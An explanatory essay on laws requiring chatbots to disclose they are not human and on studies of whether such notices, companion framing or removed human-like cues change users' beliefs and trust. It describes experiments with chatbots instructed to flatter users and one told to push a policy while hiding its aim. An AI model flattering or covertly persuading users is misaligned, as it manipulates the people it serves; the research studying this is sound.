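A notice that a chatbot is not human corrects a user's belief about what it is, but doesn't settle what it understands, what it feels or what she can rely on it to do. A dog isn't human either, but its owner can reasonably think that it is fond of her. In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), public health researcher Linnea Laestadius says that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". A user may also trust her companion with a secret, although Higley (2026) reports in *Ask the expert* that companion platforms lack the legal confidentiality protections that therapists have.

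### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. If a reasonable person would be misled into believing the chatbot was human, the company must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that it is artificially generated and not human. A company whose chatbot is obviously artificial may therefore not have to give adult users this notice.

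The rules are stricter when the company knows that a user is a minor. It must tell the minor that they are interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be misled. By default, it must also remind them at least every three hours during a continuing interaction that they should take a break and that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. A teenager who chats for an hour each evening would probably never see this reminder. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

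*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), in force since 5 November 2025, requires a companion's operator to tell every user, including adults, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is due when an interaction begins, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. A separate New York State Senate bill would have added that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion". Higley's article attributes that statement to the enacted law, which doesn't contain it.

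On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law that leaves the notices in place and bans many of the human-like cues for users under 18 (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide chatbots to let people know that they are dealing with AI, but it doesn't prescribe a particular interface (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). The Act as adopted in 2024 makes an exception where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person that they are dealing with AI.

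### Videos about companions and machines

What people hear about language models can change what they think the models understand and feel. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch no video or one of three, each less than five minutes long. The "machine" video explained how the models generate text, the "tool" video described the tasks they suit, and the "companion" video presented them as potential social partners with intentions. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and basic account of how the models learn.

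Participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 and combines the three groups that did not see the companion video.

| Rating | Companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
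| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video mentioned, so participants inferred more than the video told them. But even after watching it, most people gave language models low ratings for emotion.

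The machine video did not detectably lower these ratings compared with no video. Emotion ratings were already close to the minimum and had little room to fall, but cognition ratings had plenty. If a five-minute video about how a model works doesn't change how people see its mind, a one-line notice seems unlikely to. However, the experiment didn't study devoted users of companion chatbots, who may start with much higher ratings.

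A second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, found the same effect on beliefs. It also tested whether the videos changed how much people relied on a model's answers to factual questions. Participants agreed with the model about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen, but those who had seen the machine video were less likely to accept self-contradictory answers (57%, compared with 62% for all participants). The questions were trivia, such as how long food takes to reach the stomach, so the result is weak evidence of whether people would follow a companion's advice on leaving a partner.

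### The case against reminders

Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argued in an opinion paper in February 2026 that compulsory reminders that a chatbot is not human may fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. Some of their claims have much more evidence than others.

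The best-supported objection to reminding users that a chatbot is not human is that they already know. In an earlier study of Replika, which its makers openly advertise as AI, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo found that people formed lasting friendships and romances with it while fully aware of what it was. If attachment doesn't depend on believing the chatbot is human, reminders that it isn't won't prevent attachment.

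They also argue that some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding strengthens attachment. A Japanese survey of 2,400 people, reported in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Shibuya, 2026), offers some support for the first claim. Of the 152 respondents who said they didn't have to worry about what the AI thought because it wasn't human, 45% had consulted it about something they couldn't tell other people, compared with 10% of the rest. But people who never discuss personal matters with an AI have little reason to say they don't have to worry about what it thinks, so the link may not show what makes people confide.

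No evidence shows that a reminder would make anyone confide more. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the first one. If reminders don't reduce attachment because users already know the chatbot isn't human, they shouldn't increase confiding either. A reminder could still matter by bringing that fact to mind at a particular moment, but then it might also reduce attachment, as its supporters hope.

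The most serious claim is that a reminder could distress an isolated person, or even encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to "join" the chatbot in its own reality. Campos-Castillo points to a young person whose final message before suicide expressed such a wish. Laestadius describes Replika users who felt suicidal after their companion began to behave erratically. These cases justify care, but neither researcher says that a reminder caused them, and a sudden change in a companion's behavior differs from a standing line of text above the chat. The claim is a conjecture, and Laestadius acknowledges that it would be hard to get ethical approval to test it on people in crisis.

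### Trials of the notice itself

Two large experiments in 2026 tested notices directly, though with ordinary chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Throughout the conversation, some of them saw a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human".

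The banner made no detectable difference to any measure. With the banner, people felt just as understood and cared for, trusted the chatbot as much, were as likely to want to use it again, and were as convinced that they had been in the right. The estimates for that conviction and for willingness to repair the conflict rule out improvements larger than about 0.15 standard deviations.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an AI label in the week before Article 50 began to apply. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot moved participants' views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly they felt towards the chatbot. It added little information, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, said afterwards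 that they had talked to an AI.

A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot's effect on their views fell to 6.3 points. This suggests that a notice can work if it contains something users don't already know.

However, new information isn't always enough. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried a banner warning that the chatbot might validate users "even when you are wrong". It slightly lowered people's trust and their interest in returning, but didn't reliably change how right they thought they were. The researchers suggest that flattery is harder to discount than a false fact because it concerns users' views of themselves. A companion's affection may be hard to discount for the same reason.

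In both experiments, adults had a single conversation with a chatbot they had no attachment to. Neither experiment measured distress or dependence over weeks, or used a reminder that interrupts a long session. The results make it unlikely that a plain notice does much for a typical adult in a first conversation, but they don't show how a reminder every three hours affects a lonely person who has talked to the same companion for a year.

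### People who are mistaken

Supporters of notices can reply that averages hide the few people who are deceived. "Some users don't know that AI chatbots are not real because they're so convincing," says Karen Shen, a doctoral student at UBC who studied 334 Reddit posts about chatbot addiction. The posts can't show how common this is, because the people who wrote them were worried about their chatbot use and evidently knew they were talking to AI.

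In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 1% to 2% of people failed to say that they had talked to an AI. On a service with a million users, that would be 10,000 to 20,000 people. The share was about the same with the label as without it, and some of these participants may have answered carelessly. The experiment also didn't include children or look specifically at people with dementia or psychosis, who may be more easily mistaken.

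The argument is still a good reason to tell people clearly once, and again whenever they ask. A notice at the start has almost no downside, and even Laestadius thinks that a chatbot should never lie about its status. Utah requires disclosure before users can reach the chatbot's features, or when they ask whether they are talking to an AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). California's test for adults protects this group less well because it depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled, so someone unusually easy to convince could miss out on a notice that New York would require.

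Repeating the notice every three hours needs a different justification. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, says users know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human anyway. He thinks a reminder "interrupts that process" of growing attachment (Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*). That is plausible, but no published trial seems to have tested it, so it is as much a conjecture as the claim that reminders drive people to despair.

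### Changing the cues instead

When users already know that a companion chatbot isn't human, changing how it talks is more promising than reminding them. In the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) conclude that people who know this may still respond as though the system had a human-like mind. Coherent, emotional, responsive language creates that impression, and the chatbot keeps using such language after the notice has gone.

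The best evidence comes from earlier experiments on flattery that Ibrahim and colleagues describe. People who talked to a flattering chatbot were less willing to repair a conflict than those who talked to one that didn't flatter them. Changing the chatbot's behaviour therefore affected what people intended to do, but adding a banner to the flattering version did not. Flattery is only one cue, though, and removing a name or a memory may not have a similar effect.

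Designers have many options besides a notice. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) lists proposals that include avoiding "I" and "me", using neutral and repetitive language, and, in a 1982 paper, accepting only numbers as answers. Few people would use a companion that accepted only numbers. Designers could instead stop a companion from claiming to miss people or to be hurt when they leave, while letting it remain friendly and attentive. This milder change would remove the statements most likely to mislead people about its feelings.

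New York's new law goes much further for minors. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits output suggesting that a chatbot is human, is alive, feels human emotions, has a personal relationship with the user or holds personal opinions. It also bans flattery and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. The law covers general chatbots as well as companions, and operators may offer these features only after establishing that the user is an adult. An adult in New York may therefore have to pass an age check before a chatbot can tell her that it cares about her. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by Levy, says that several categories are broad or undefined, and asks what separates ordinary responsiveness from banned behaviour.

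Removing cues can also do harm. The law bars a chatbot from using anything a minor told it about their health or personal life in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours before. Read literally, this would stop it from considering that a teenager had mentioned suicidal thoughts the previous day. Some people benefit from a companion's warmth. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study of young adults who used a companion chatbot, 3% of whom said it had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. Suddenly making an existing companion colder could also cause the kind of distress that Laestadius found among Replika users, so it would be safer for a company to start the change with new accounts.

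A trial could settle much of this by giving new users a companion that either does or doesn't talk about having feelings, with or without regular reminders that it is not human, and following them for several months. Researchers should ask users what they think the companion understands and feels, what they would rely on it for, and whether they think it is human. Laestadius notes that the companies already hold most of the relevant data, and wants them to share it with researchers and commit to publishing the findings, whatever they are.
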